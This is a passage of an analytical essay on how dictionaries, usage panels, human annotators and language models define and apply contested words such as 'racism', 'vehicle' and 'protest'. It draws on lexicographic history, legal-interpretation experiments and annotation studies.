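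Editors have handled the dispute over whom "woman" covers in different ways. The first sense in the OED is "an adult female human being", and Merriam-Webster has the similar "an adult female person". Whom these definitions cover depends on the meaning of "female". In Merriam-Webster's entry for that word, one sense concerns the capacity to bear young or produce eggs, and another concerns gender identity. Cambridge's editors kept a definition like the OED's and in 2022 added a second, for an adult who "lives and identifies as female" though they may have been assigned a different sex at birth.

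Cambridge's more explicit solution can draw objections from both sides. Readers who think that trans women are women in the ordinary sense may dislike the separate definition, as some readers disliked the separate subsense of "marriage", while readers who think they are not may object to including it at all. Merriam-Webster's solution is less conspicuous, but a reader who follows the definition to "female" finds the same two uses there.

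### The revision of "racism"

Merriam-Webster's editors had not revised their entry for "racism" in decades when a reader wrote to them in late May 2020. Snopes' *Did Merriam-Webster Update Its Definition of 'Racism' To Say Only White People* (2020) reproduces the entry's three senses at the time. The first was a belief that race is "the primary determinant of human traits and capacities" and makes one race inherently superior. The second covered a doctrine or political programme based on that assumption, and "a political or social system founded on racism". The third was "racial prejudice or discrimination".

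The reader was Kennedy Mitchum, a 22-year-old Black woman from Missouri who had just graduated with a degree in law, politics and society. People had been sending her screenshots of the entry to prove that what she called racism wasn't racism. DW's *US dictionary to revise definition of racism* (2020) quotes her as writing on Facebook, "It's not just disliking someone because of their race". She wanted the entry to mention the systematic oppression of a group. The police killing of George Floyd had started large protests against racism, and the exchange soon became news.

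An editor replied that the next version would make the reference to systemic or institutional racism "even more explicit", according to *The Dictionary Definition of Racism*, on the website GrammarBook. Peter Sokolowski, Merriam-Webster's editor at large, explained that the second sense already covered what Mitchum wanted. He told GBH, a public broadcaster in Boston, that the wording was short because editors had written it for a printed book. He also told Snopes that the editors' research had found few new uses of "racism", but that people were using the word more often, especially about systemic oppression.

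A rumour spread that the new entry would say that only white people could be racist. Sokolowski called this "entirely untrue", and Snopes rated it false.

In the revised entry, the first sense still covers belief in racial superiority, but it now also includes behaviour and attitudes that reflect that belief, as well as prejudice and discrimination, which used to be a separate sense. Nothing in this first sense limits racism to white people. The second sense begins with "the systemic oppression of a racial group" to the social, economic and political advantage of another. A cross-reference then gives white supremacy as the specific case, followed by the old wording about a system founded on racism.

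### The charge of activism

Critics had objected before the new wording appeared. The American Spectator's *Merriam-Webster to Redefine 'Racism' to Include 'Systemic Oppression'* mocked the dictionary for joining a fight against "racism", which the article put in quotation marks. New Discourses' *Redefining "Racism"* (2020) argued more carefully against what it called "activist lexicography".

That case depends on separating three uses of the word, which the linguist John McWhorter had numbered like software versions. In the first, racism is a belief about races. In the second, it is a system designed by people with such beliefs. In the third, it is any system that produces racial inequality, whatever the people in it believe or intend. The old entry covered the first two. New Discourses argued that academics and activists used the third, while ordinary speakers who said "systemic racism"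 usually had prejudiced people in mind. One of its examples is the film *Just Mercy*, which Warner Bros. made free to watch so that people could learn about systemic racism. In the film, a man is wrongly convicted of murder because of false testimony and because a prosecutor hid evidence. New Discourses pointed out that the same system would not have convicted him if the officials had been honest.

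Sokolowski answered the general charge by saying that "activism doesn't change the dictionary, but activism can change the language". The distinction is sound, within limits. Mitchum's email prompted the editors to review the entry, as readers' complaints had with "gender", but a request or complaint isn't evidence for or against a revision. The editors would have been wrong to change the definition because she asked, without enough citations to support the change.

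The editors had promised to make the second sense clearer, but the critics were right that the new wording also changes what it covers. A system "founded on racism" needs a founder with racist beliefs, while "systemic oppression" doesn't explicitly require anyone to hold such beliefs. But "oppression" is a stronger word than "inequality". A difference in average income between two groups would fit McWhorter's third use, but many speakers would want to know more before calling it oppression. The new sense therefore lies between his second and third uses.

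### Whether leaving a sense out is neutral

Sokolowski said the editors' job was to report the "established meanings" of words. By that standard, if the systemic sense was established, leaving it out would have meant taking a side, because people were already using the entry to win arguments with Mitchum. Franklin argues more broadly that for dictionaries, "the decision to be 'apolitical' is itself a political one". Editors always choose which senses to include, how to order them and which examples to print.

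Franklin is right about the choices, but the argument works equally well against including a sense. It can't show which choice describes the language better, so editors have to decide that from the evidence.

People have applied "racism" to institutions since at least 1967. Snopes quotes the civil rights activists Stokely Carmichael and Charles V. Hamilton, who that year called it individual racism when people stone a black family for moving into a white neighbourhood, and institutional racism when black people remain trapped in decaying slums, at the mercy of landlords and loan sharks. McWhorter, in RealClearPolicy's *The Dictionary Definition of Racism Has to Change* (2020), also dates such uses to the 1960s. A dictionary entry that mentioned only personal belief would have misdescribed about fifty years of usage.

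The old entry did mention systems. The harder question was whether a system could be racist without anyone's racist beliefs behind it, and most of the public evidence doesn't settle that. People's use of "institutional racism" shows what they mean by the whole phrase, not by "racism" alone, just as "gay marriage" didn't prove that "marriage" had two senses. The best evidence would be citations in which writers call an outcome "racism", without a modifier, while accepting that nobody intended it. Merriam-Webster's files may contain many of these. Sokolowski summarised the research without giving numbers, and New Discourses relied on a handful of examples, so neither side gave outsiders enough evidence to check its claims.

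A usage note could have reported that many speakers reserve the word for prejudice, while many scholars apply it to unequal outcomes. The old entry had a note, but it covered the descriptive role of dictionaries in general and warned that quoting one was unlikely to persuade an opponent. Gallie thought that people who recognised a concept as contested might argue better, because they would see rival uses as a source of useful criticism. He also considered that some might give up on persuasion and decide "to damn the heretics" instead.

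### Who counts as an expert on a moral word

New Discourses also expressed concern about a report that the editors working on "racism" would consult experts in black studies. Consulting experts would not have been controversial for a scientific word like "angina pectoris". Merriam-Webster assigns such words to separate science definers, who follow the technical literature.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam explained why this is reasonable in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975). Most people who buy gold can't reliably tell it from a good imitation, but they can still use "gold" to mean gold because they rely on others who can test the metal. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour. It depends on ordinary speakers being willing to accept correction. A customer whose ring fails the test will normally admit that it was never gold, rather than claim to have meant something else by the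 word.

Speakers seem much less willing to accept correction about "racism". Robin DiAngelo, who runs workshops on race and defines racism as a system of unequal power, complains that white participants regularly leave still insisting that they aren't racist. She attributes this to discomfort with the subject, while New Discourses attributes it to the ordinary meaning of the word, quoting her admission that the "dominant conceptualization" of racism is about people who consciously dislike others because of their race. Either way, the participants aren't deferring to her as they would to a jeweller. One trainer's experience is thin evidence about English speakers in general, but it is the right kind of evidence, because it shows how people behave when corrected.

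"Gender" is an intermediate case, because an editor who followed only the medical writers would describe only part of the language.

Evnine's comparison between Putnam and Gallie suggests why experts have less authority over some words. "Gold" applies to anything of the same kind as agreed samples of gold, and a chemist can test whether a ring qualifies. "Christianity", on Evnine's account, applies to whatever is the true heir of a historical tradition. A historian may know far more about that tradition than other people do, but has no comparable test for identifying its heir. Specialists also argue about their own value words. Bowker (2026), in *When I say essentially contested concept*, offers medical educators the examples of an accreditation body defining "competence" and a faculty meeting about "professionalism", and remarks that people in such debates "rarely converge".

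In *Metalinguistic Value Disagreement*, Rast borrows from Putnam in a different way. He proposes that a value word has a core meaning, the minimum that speakers share in order to coordinate what they do, and a "noumenal" meaning, which is supposed to reflect how things really are. On this view, people who argue about justice can share enough of the word's meaning to understand each other while disagreeing about what justice really is. An editor can collect evidence for the core meaning, but no collection of sentences would reveal the noumenal meaning, and there is no agreed method for finding it.

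Experts can still settle part of a dispute. An economist can establish whether a bank refuses black applicants more often than white applicants with the same income and credit history. If nobody at the bank holds a racist belief, the economist has no special authority over whether to call the result racism. A developer who consults specialists about a value word should therefore ask whether the specialists are answering a question about the facts or about how to use the word. It also helps to know whether the word has a legal sense, because a legislature or court can fix what "discrimination" means in a statute. No institution can do the same for "fair" or "cruel" in ordinary English. Even dictionary editors who poll respected writers on disputed usage learn only what those writers think.

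## The American Heritage usage panel

The best-known poll of writers on disputed usage began as a commercial response to *Webster's Third*. James Parton, president of the American Heritage Publishing Company, tried to buy Merriam-Webster during the uproar over that dictionary. When he failed, he decided to publish a rival that would give firmer advice. David Skinner, who served on the usage panel and wrote its history for the *Washington Examiner*, credits the rival's first editor, William Morris, with the idea of asking distinguished people to vote. Morris sent out the first ballot in 1964, and the *American Heritage Dictionary* appeared in 1969.

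### Members, ballots and notes

The original panel had 105 members, including the poets Langston Hughes and Marianne Moore, the Nobel-winning chemist Glenn Seaborg, and several people who had attacked *Webster's Third* in print. Eleven were women and six were under 50. The Millions' *Prescriptivists vs. Descriptivists* (2012) puts their average age at 68 and describes them as mostly white. More than a tenth of them had died within a couple of years of the dictionary's publication.

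The panel considered about 600 items for the first edition. Steve Kleinedler, who worked on the dictionary for 22 years and later managed the panel, described the routine in a podcast interview, Grammar Girl's *Asking experts about language*. In the 1960s members received 20 or 30 questions at a time, three or four times a year. Later ballots went out about once a year. Members typically read a sentence containing the disputed word and judged whether it was acceptable, which in Kleinedler's time usually meant whether they would use it in "edited prose". A few questions were about speech instead. For the first edition, 99% of the panel rejected "It ain't likely", but 16% would allow "ain't I?" in conversation.

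The dictionary's editors, not the panel, wrote the usage notes. The scholar Thomas Creswell counted 502 notes in the 1971 printing and found the panel's opinion in only 226 of them, sometimes just in passing. The staff wrote the rest on their own authority. The publisher's advertising suggested a much larger role for the panel, and in 1973 Alma Graham, the editor who reported on pronouns in schoolbooks, complained about "crediting them with work they did not do".

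Members judged whether a use was acceptable far more often than what a word meant. Those who objected to "contact" as a verb knew what it meant. Some questions came closer to meaning. For example, 84% of the first panel said that "bimonthly" should mean every two months, not every two weeks. One of the last ballots, according to Michigan Public's *Is your cohort a group effort or a one-person show?* (2017), tested "The cashiered dictator and his cohorts have all written their memoirs", in which a cohort seems to be one companion rather than a group. Even then, members approved or disapproved of a sense that the editors had already identified. A developer who wants to know whether a hiring policy is sexist has to ask people about the policy, not about the word "sexism", as the panel's ballot did.

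Houghton Mifflin Harcourt, by then the dictionary's publisher, ended the panel on 1 February 2018, citing falling demand for printed dictionaries.

### What the percentages measured

In 1974 Graham warned the publisher that many of the notes were out of date, and mentioned that 57% of the panel had once disapproved of "sexism" as a word "because they didn't know what it meant". Graham campaigned against sexist language, so this account isn't neutral, but it's believable because the word was so new then. Yes-or-no votes don't show whether members dislike a word or don't know it. Similarly, an annotator may mark a comment "not hateful" after missing the slang that makes it hateful. An "I don't know" option would help in both cases.

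Graham's other example was the verb "bus", as in "to bus children". In 1965, 48% of the panel accepted it. By 1970, after five years of argument over how to desegregate American schools, 91% did. Turnover can't explain much of this. If a tenth of the members had died, all of them had voted no, and all their replacements had voted yes, approval would have risen by about ten points. It rose by 43, which means many members must have changed their minds.

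Over longer periods, it is harder to tell whether panelists changed their minds or the panel's membership changed. Approval of "contact" as a verb rose from 34% in 1969 to 65% in 1988 and 94% in 2004, by which time much of the original panel had retired or died. TIME reports that 96.7% rejected "prioritize" in the 1970s, but only 47% did in 1997. Kleinedler trusts long series like these more than single results, and warns against reading much into a difference like that between 86% and 74%. Although two random samples of 200 people would seldom differ that much by chance, the panel was never a random sample, and a small change in the test sentence could easily change the vote.

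The panel came to accept most disputed words more readily over time. The notable exception was "hopefully" in the sense "it is hoped". In 1969, 44% of the panel accepted it. By the 1992 edition, 27% did, according to the usage note quoted in alt.usage.english's *"Hopefully", "thankfully"*. The Stanford University News Service, announcing that edition, reported that 80% rejected one test sentence.

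Other writers, by contrast, were using "hopefully" in this sense more often. In a sample from a corpus of American English, Language Log's *Hopefully history* finds this sense in 1% of uses from the 1940s, 35% from the 1960s and 76% from the 2000s. A large majority of the panel accepted "mercifully" in the same construction, so the objection wasn't really grammatical. According to the dictionary's usage guide, quoted in Language Log's *The H-word*, "hopefully" had become a sign of a writer "unaware of the canons of usage".

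An editor who relied on the panel alone would therefore have been wrong about how Americans used "hopefully". But the vote was a good measure of the risk that people would think less of someone for using the word, at least among people who write for a living. An editor couldn't have warned readers of that risk from the corpus alone.

### Critics and defenders

Patrick Kilburn, who worked out the members' ages, asked what "such a huddle of arthritic ancients" could know about the language of 1970. Anthony Wolk, an English professor, called the panel "inevitably a biased and hence suspect instrument" because its members weren't chosen at random. Wolk had taught about 40 black students who routinely said "ain't", and he accused the panel of "linguistic racism" for dismissing the word.

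Skinner replies that a desk dictionary is a guide to standard English, and that people buy one because they want to sound educated. This is a fair answer about "ain't", because a reader preparing for a job interview needs to know that many educated people look down on the word. It is a weaker answer to Kilburn, because a panel can also be out of touch with educated usage, as the early vote on "bus" suggests.

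The linguist Geoffrey Nunberg, who later chaired the panel, admitted that it was flawed but thought it better than nothing. For the 1992 edition, he and his colleagues recruited 75 new members, looking especially for women, minorities, younger people and linguists, which brought the total to 173. He also wanted to see where men and women disagreed. In a sentence about "early man" and "modern man", 92% of the men but only 58% of the women accepted "man" to mean people in general. If the original panel of 94 men and 11 women had voted in those proportions, 88% would have accepted it overall, compared with 75% on a panel with equal numbers of men and women. Most members would have accepted the usage on either panel, but the lower figure gives a writer much more reason to choose another word.

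Later editors looked for members from more regions and, Skinner recalls, for more conservatives. The American Heritage Dictionary's *The Usage Panel* gives the last list of nearly 200 members, almost all of whom worked with words. They include novelists, professors, a cartoonist and the crossword editor of the *New York Times*. Recruiting more widely by age, sex and politics did little to answer the charge that the panelists represented one class. Their similar backgrounds may be why "hopefully" fared no better with the new members than with the old.

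### The panel and majority labelling

| | Usage panel | Majority labelling |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Editors invited named people known for their skill with language | Developers hire paid annotators, usually anonymous |
| Splits | Most editions gave percentages | The final label shows only which side won |
| Repeated polling | Editors asked again after years, to follow changes in opinion | Annotators may see an item twice, to check their consistency |
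| Reasons | Members could add remarks, and editors printed some | A label comes without a reason |
| Freedom to disagree | Editors could report the vote and advise otherwise | The winning label becomes the training target |

The panel's advantages depended on how the editors presented its judgments. In the second edition, of 1982, new editors replaced the percentages with the words "majority" and "minority" and deleted the members' livelier remarks. A reader could no longer tell a vote of 55% from one of 95%. The panel had divided 55 to 45 over "The college boasts one of the finest auditoriums in New York", but the new editors printed that sentence as an ordinary example without mentioning the split. The third edition restored the percentages.

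The members' remarks gave reasons, which the percentages lacked. Isaac Asimov called "balding" "distasteful but necessary", while Katherine Anne Porter called it "entirely vulgar". Both disliked the word, but only Asimov thought English needed it. Reasons can also reveal a flaw in the question. Skinner found it hard to judge a word when something else in the test sentence was badly written. Kleinedler says that when the editors realised members might have been objecting to some other fault, they fixed the sentence and asked again the following year. An annotator who marks a chatbot's reply "unfair" because it is rude creates the same problem.

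Kleinedler said the editors never overruled the panel, because a usage note had room for both the vote and the evidence of use. Earlier editors had been less deferential. In 1969, 95% of the panel rejected "their" in "nobody thinks the criticism applies to their own work". The 1982 editors spent five paragraphs arguing for a more liberal view of such pronouns and never mentioned the vote. Nunberg handled "hopefully" better, giving readers enough information to decide for themselves whether to use it. He told them that most of the panel rejected the word, that reputable publications used it widely, and that the grammatical case against it didn't "hold water".

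### Expert and crowd annotators

Developers who distrust a crowd of paid annotators can turn to specialists, as Morris turned to famous writers, though this sometimes makes little difference. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of anti-immigrant comments on TikTok, an expert relabelled 120 comments without seeing the crowd's labels and agreed with the crowd majority on 88.3% of them, even though 39 of the 120 had divided the crowd. Agreement was slightly higher, at 91.7%, on the more factual question of whether a comment referred to immigrants at all. With only one expert, this comparison can't show how far experts agree with one another.

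Experts in other studies often disagree. Between two and four experts judged each of the 450 Swedish posts in *BiaSWE* (2025). Everyone who judged the post called it hate speech in 172 cases, and at least one person did in 288. The amount of hate speech in the dataset therefore depends heavily on the rule for combining their answers. Experts may also set a different threshold from other people. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) cites a finding by Waseem that amateurs label more text as hate speech than experts do, even when both groups have had training. This difference doesn't show that the experts apply the term correctly.

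With only a few annotators, one person can greatly change the results. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new annotator found stigma in 66.7% of items, while two experienced annotators found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. People's own values can also affect their judgments. *Whose Values?* (2025) asked people which of 19 values they saw in social media posts. For eight of the values, including achievement and personal security, how strongly a person held the value helped predict whether they saw it in a post.

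Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, looked more closely at why experts disagree. Three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about suicide, psychosis, addiction and other problems. They had a written rubric with eight five-point scales, and practised using it together for 90 minutes. The study measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the replies. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, below the usual minimum of 0.40.

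Agreement was lowest on "boundaries and ethical disclaimers". One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a score of 2. Another gave 170 replies a 4, including 163 that the first had given a 2. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist said that a high score required the chatbot to remind users that it was an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Averaging a 2 and a 4 gives a 3, which doesn't reflect either psychiatrist's opinion.

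Jafari and colleagues doubt that further discussion could resolve this disagreement, because one of the psychiatrists would have to give up a clinical philosophy. That seems too pessimistic, at least for this scale. If the rubric had separate questions, as a developer could write for "fair", the two psychiatrists could probably agree on whether a reply contains a reminder and whether it suggests professional help. They would then disagree only about whether a chatbot ought to give the reminder.

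Some of the other evidence for rival philosophies is less secure. The study describes 5 as the best score on every scale, but interprets the stricter psychiatrist's averages of 4.73 and 4.78 on the two harm scales as a sign that this psychiatrist saw more harm than the others did. If 5 was the best score on those scales too, this psychiatrist saw less harm than the others. Each psychiatrist also rated each reply only once, so the study can't show how consistent any of them was.

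Experts do agree about some features of chatbot replies. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 replies for how far they soothed, reframed or endorsed. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.80, 0.69 and 0.40 respectively, although with so few replies the last could plausibly be between 0.04 and 0.64. Raters don't always need specialist training to agree. For *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), clinicians helped to write criteria for judging replies to users with symptoms of psychosis, and non-specialist raters reached substantial agreement using those criteria. These studies used different replies and scales, so their scores aren't directly comparable. But they suggest that a developer may get more agreement by having experts improve the criteria than by having them vote on replies.

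### Deliberation among annotators

The usage panel voted by post and later by email. Its members may have met only once, for drinks at a New York hotel in 1977. Researchers have since tested what happens when annotators discuss their answers.

Discussion can help people find a right answer when there is one. *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) found that it can make crowd workers more accurate at classifying text. In *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd* (Khadar, Runningen and colleagues, 2025), annotators deliberated with a language model that asked them Socratic questions, so they didn't all have to be available at once. Accuracy rose on the task that had known answers. For most value words there is no known answer to check against, so the effect of discussion has to be judged from the labels and reasons people give.

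The annotators for *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, reviewed their disagreements and sorted them into errors, compatible answers and subjective differences. They had initially given identical answers for 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected the errors and counted compatible answers as agreement, they agreed on at least 72% of comments for every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective, usually because annotators had read the comment differently.

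Discussion can also improve the guidelines. For *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma* (2026), two clinicians scored the severity of stigmatising passages and discussed any pair of scores more than a point apart. They resolved most of these disagreements, and the researchers averaged the remaining scores. When a discussion revealed a situation the written scheme didn't cover, the researchers revised the scheme. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) describes a similar process with crowd workers, who met online in groups of two or three. They could leave only after someone had proposed a guideline, which may have made some proposals hasty. The researchers added five of these guidelines to the instructions for labelling toxicity.

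Explaining a judgement doesn't necessarily make people less sure of it. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) compared annotators who were prompted to draw on their own experience with others who weren't. With the prompt, reasons based on the annotator's own position, such as a personal episode or group membership, rose from 20.8% to 50.8% of explanations. But 70.8% of the prompted explanations committed to a single reading, compared with 64.2% of the others. A developer who asks for reasons can expect to understand the disagreement better, but not to resolve it.

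When a group reaches agreement, it may lose a distinction. For *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025), annotators labelled sentences about autism, first alone and then as a group. Working alone, half of them put certain sentences in a middle category, ableist but not specifically anti-autistic. The group labelled all of those sentences "explicitly anti-autistic". The annotators who had used the middle category may have been persuaded or may have given way, and only their individual labels show that they had seen a difference.

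## Whether a written definition fixes how a word is applied

Discussion among annotators often produces a better written definition, but the definition helps only if it changes how the people and models that read it apply the word. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, detailed guidelines made annotators agree much more often, but a short definition like one in a dictionary did not. Agreement also doesn't show whether readers applied the word as other speakers would. Legal scholars have tested that more directly, because American judges often quote dictionaries as evidence of how ordinary people understand a law.

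### People applying a dictionary definition

Tobia (2020), in *Testing Ordinary Meaning*, began with a well-known puzzle in legal philosophy, the rule "no vehicles in the park". Tobia recruited 206 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and randomly divided them into three groups. All three groups judged the same ten things, including a bus, a bicycle, an airplane, a golf cart and a toy car.

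- The ordinary-judgement group received no information and simply answered whether each thing was a vehicle.
- The dictionary group read a definition: "a means of carrying or transporting something", or "an agent of transmission: carrier".
- The corpus group saw about 50 words that often appear near "vehicle", such as "electric", "motor" and "parking", and nine extracts from news articles that used it.

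Tobia replaced "vehicle" with a made-up word, "ailac", in the dictionary group's definition and the corpus group's extracts, then asked both groups whether a bicycle was an ailac. If they had seen the word "vehicle", they could have ignored the evidence and relied on what they already knew about vehicles.

The definition worked well for these ten things. The percentage of people who said yes to each was similar in the dictionary and ordinary-judgement groups, with a correlation of 0.93. The corpus group was much stricter. Only about half accepted a bus as a vehicle, and most rejected bicycles, airplanes and golf carts, which most people say are vehicles.

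But nearly all of the ten things were vehicles, so even a very broad definition would misclassify few of them. A later experiment used 25 things, including crutches, a zip line and a baby carrier worn on the shoulder. The participants were 201 people from Mechanical Turk, 232 law students from Harvard, Yale and Columbia, and 96 American judges. This time the definition was too broad. Most of the judges who used it classed the baby carrier as a vehicle, and 32.3% classed crutches as vehicles, compared with 8.3% of the judges who relied on ordinary judgement. Judges who used corpus evidence excluded too much, and 80.8% of them said that airplanes were not vehicles.

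Legal training made little difference. Judges, students and online participants gave similar answers in each condition. All three groups split about evenly over whether a canoe is a vehicle, so there is no ordinary verdict on canoes for a definition to match.

### How far the verdicts diverged

Tobia converted these results into error rates. If more than half of the ordinary-judgement group called something a vehicle, he treated "yes" as the right answer and counted each "no" in the other groups as an error. For example, every judge in the ordinary-judgement group called a bus a vehicle, but only 68% of those using corpus evidence did, an error rate of 32%. The judges' average error rate was 29.9% with the dictionary and 30.3% with the corpus. Across all the groups, Tobia puts the average at 20% to 35%, and the rate for the hardest items at 80% to 100%.

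This method overstates the divergence. Suppose 60% of the ordinary-judgement group and 60% of the dictionary group call a canoe a vehicle. The definition has produced the same split as ordinary judgement, but the method gives it an error rate of 40%. Some of the error also comes from carelessness, since about 5% of the online participants denied that a vehicle is a vehicle.

Tobia also reports the difference between the two groups' percentages, which avoids the canoe problem. The average gap between the dictionary and ordinary-judgement groups was between 16.7 and 22.4 percentage points, and the gap for the corpus groups was slightly larger. Each condition had only about 30 judges, so chance must account for part of their figures, but the gap was also large in the biggest experiment.

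That experiment tested ten words, including "weapon", "labor", "furniture" and "food", with 2,835 participants. Tobia showed some people the first definition in Merriam-Webster's online dictionary with its examples, and others the definition alone. The average gap was 18.4 points with examples and 20.8 without. People who saw the examples said yes less often, so the examples seem to have narrowed how they read the definition.

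Tobia concludes that dictionary definitions tend to be broad. They were broader than the corpus evidence, and the definition of "vehicle" was also broader than ordinary judgement. Across the ten words, however, people relying on ordinary judgement were the most willing to say that a word applied. Their odds of saying so were about twice those of people given the full definition, so if half of the definition group accepted something, roughly two thirds of the ordinary-judgement group would. The trouble with crutches therefore seems to come from one loose definition, that of "vehicle", and a specification writer should expect some definitions to cover too much and others too little.

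### Objections to the experiment

Lee and Mouritsen replied in *The Corpus and the Critics* (2021). Lee was a justice on the Utah Supreme Court, and the two had promoted the corpus method that Tobia tested. They pointed out that they had discussed several definitions of "vehicle", including one limited to automobiles, and that Tobia had picked a very broad one. This criticism is fair for the experiments on "vehicle" but weaker for the experiment with ten words, although Lee and Mouritsen also questioned why Tobia used only the first definition there.

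Lee and Mouritsen also objected that Tobia never told the ordinary-judgement group how strict to be. Some people may have asked themselves whether a golf cart could possibly count as a vehicle, and others whether it was a typical one, and Lee and Mouritsen wrote that we will never know who asked which.

But another of Tobia's experiments suggests that most people used the permissive standard, at least for the original ten things. He asked 82 other people how far they agreed that each thing was "technically" a vehicle, and how far they agreed that it was a "prototypical" one. The ordinary-judgement group's answers had a correlation of 0.99 with the "technically" ratings and 0.72 with the "prototypical" ones.

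The corpus group's answers instead correlated with the "prototypical" ratings, at 0.93. Most people agree, when asked, that an airplane is a vehicle, but writers seldom call it one, so people reading the corpus evidence have little reason to classify it that way.

Lee and Mouritsen doubt that survey answers are a better standard than a corpus. People who answer a survey know they are being studied, and they may reason about a word differently than they do when they use it. This is a serious problem for a court that wants to know what a law communicated to its readers. It matters less to a developer, because annotators, like Tobia's participants, look at a case and decide whether a word applies.

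Their objection about context applies to annotation too. Tobia asked about vehicles without mentioning any rule, but someone might count a canoe as a vehicle under an insurance policy and not under a park's ban on vehicles. Similarly, an annotator might call an advertisement manipulative in conversation but not think it bad enough to break a rule against manipulation.

The two sides later agreed on some points. Tobia, Egbert and Lee (2023), in *Triangulating Ordinary Meaning*, proposed that judges should sometimes combine dictionaries and other traditional tools with corpora and surveys. Gries, Slocum and Tobia, in *Corpus-linguistic approaches to lexical statutory meaning*, outlined a corpus method based on a word's features. This method might classify an airplane as a vehicle even if few writers had called it one.

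Tobia's dictionary group had a definition without a familiar word attached. Someone reading a specification has both the definition and the word, and can rely on what they already understand the word to mean. A language model can do the same, because it learns how people use "terrorism" from its training data before a researcher gives it a definition.

### Models with competing definitions

Language models could already write good definitions in 2023. *Word Definitions from Large Language Models* (2023) compared definitions of 2,512 words from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with those in three dictionaries. The researchers checked the 50 words for which GPT-4's definition seemed furthest in meaning from Merriam-Webster's. GPT-4 recognised 48 of them, and almost all of its definitions matched the dictionary's main sense. The models weren't simply copying the dictionaries, since Merriam-Webster and Dictionary.com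 shared about twice as many long strings of text with each other as either did with a model.

*Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models follow a definition written by somebody else, which is a different task from writing a standard one. The paper covers six concepts that researchers define in competing ways: protest, assassination, terrorism, hate speech, climate contrarianism and fake news. Its 25 definitions come from published studies and codebooks, which are the written rules that researchers give to annotators. Three models, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and Claude Sonnet 5, labelled the same texts using each definition of a concept in turn, with the rest of the prompt unchanged.

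A model could answer "include", "exclude" or "indeterminate", the last for texts that lacked a fact the definition required. For two definitions $d$ and $d'$, the disagreement rate is the share of texts that received different labels:

$$\delta_{d,d'} = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U} \mathbf{1}\left[\,y_{u,d} \neq y_{u,d'}\,\right]$$

Here $U$ is the set of texts that the model labelled under both definitions, and $y_{u,d}$ is the label it gave to text $u$ under definition $d$. The term in the sum is 1 when the two labels differ and 0 when they match. Definition sensitivity is this rate averaged over all pairs of competing definitions, with ten pairs for protest and six for each other concept.

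Some labels would change even if the definitions required the same thing, because wording affects models' output. Mamaev and colleagues therefore paraphrased seven of the definitions, twice each, without changing their rules. They call the average disagreement between wordings of one definition the "paraphrase floor". Tobia's error rates would have been easier to interpret with a similar measure of how often ordinary speakers disagree with one another.

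The table gives definition sensitivity for each concept and model, with the paraphrase floor in parentheses. All figures are percentages of texts.

| Concept | Gemma | Qwen | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protest | 39.5 (5.6) | 44.1 (8.7) | 47.1 (12.0) |
| Assassination | 53.7 (11.7) | 40.3 (15.2) | 48.6 (12.1) |
| Terrorism | 41.1 (13.8) | 22.1 (10.9) | 38.8 (13.9) |
| Hate speech | 3.4 (1.6) | 5.0 (2.2) | 2.9 (1.4) |
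| Climate contrarianism | 19.9 (7.6) | 30.4 (11.8) | 21.0 (11.8) |
| Fake news | 17.2 (9.7) | 14.3 (4.9) | 61.0 (22.2) |

Changing the definition altered 2.9% to 61.0% of labels (definition sensitivity), and rewording it altered 1.4% to 22.2% (the floor). In every row, changing the definition altered 1.8 to 7.0 times as many labels as rewording it.

One text described about a dozen people protesting outside a high school to ask a school board member to resign. All three models counted the event as a protest when the definition required at least three participants. When the definition required at least 50, all three excluded it and cited that minimum as their reason. The models also changed their labels for the stabbing of a government minister, who survived, depending on whether the definition of assassination required the victim to die.

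The choice of definition had a very large effect on how many protests a researcher would count. The share of the same 3,249 texts labelled as protests ranged from 5.5% (Qwen with the strictest definition) to 72.0% (Sonnet with the loosest). Each model's range was nearly as wide, and the order of the five definitions by share labelled was the same for all three models.

Much of the difference comes from missing information. With the strictest definition, Gemma included 9.1% of the texts and labelled another 63.2% indeterminate, often because news reports omit facts such as the size of the crowd. A project that allowed only yes or no would need a rule for those texts, and that rule could raise the share included by as much as 63 percentage points.

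Definitions can change a study's conclusions as well as its counts. Mamaev and colleagues cite the political scientist Nicholas Sambanis, who in 2004 tried twelve definitions of civil war and got a different list of outbreaks from each. The definition affected how well mountainous terrain, oil and ethnic diversity predicted a war, though income and population remained strong predictors.

### Two misleading figures

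The highest and lowest figures in the table both need careful interpretation. Sonnet's 61.0% for fake news provides almost no information about individual texts. Each text was a one-sentence claim, and applying the definitions required facts that a single sentence can't supply, such as what kind of outlet published the claim. Sonnet also received its texts in batches of up to 50, unlike the other two models, and tended to give a whole batch the same label.

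With one definition, it excluded nearly every text. With two others, it labelled nearly every text indeterminate. With the fourth, it labelled four of the twelve batches indeterminate and excluded the other eight. Comparing these four sets of labels in pairs gives disagreement rates of about 0, one third, two thirds, two thirds, 1 and 1, and their average is

$$\frac{0 + \frac{1}{3} + \frac{2}{3} + \frac{2}{3} + 1 + 1}{6} \approx 0.61$$

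The 22.2% floor comes entirely from the same four batches. When Sonnet labelled one of them again with an identical prompt, all 50 labels changed. The experiment therefore has twelve independent observations here rather than 600. If this result is excluded, the highest definition sensitivity is Gemma's 53.7% for assassination.

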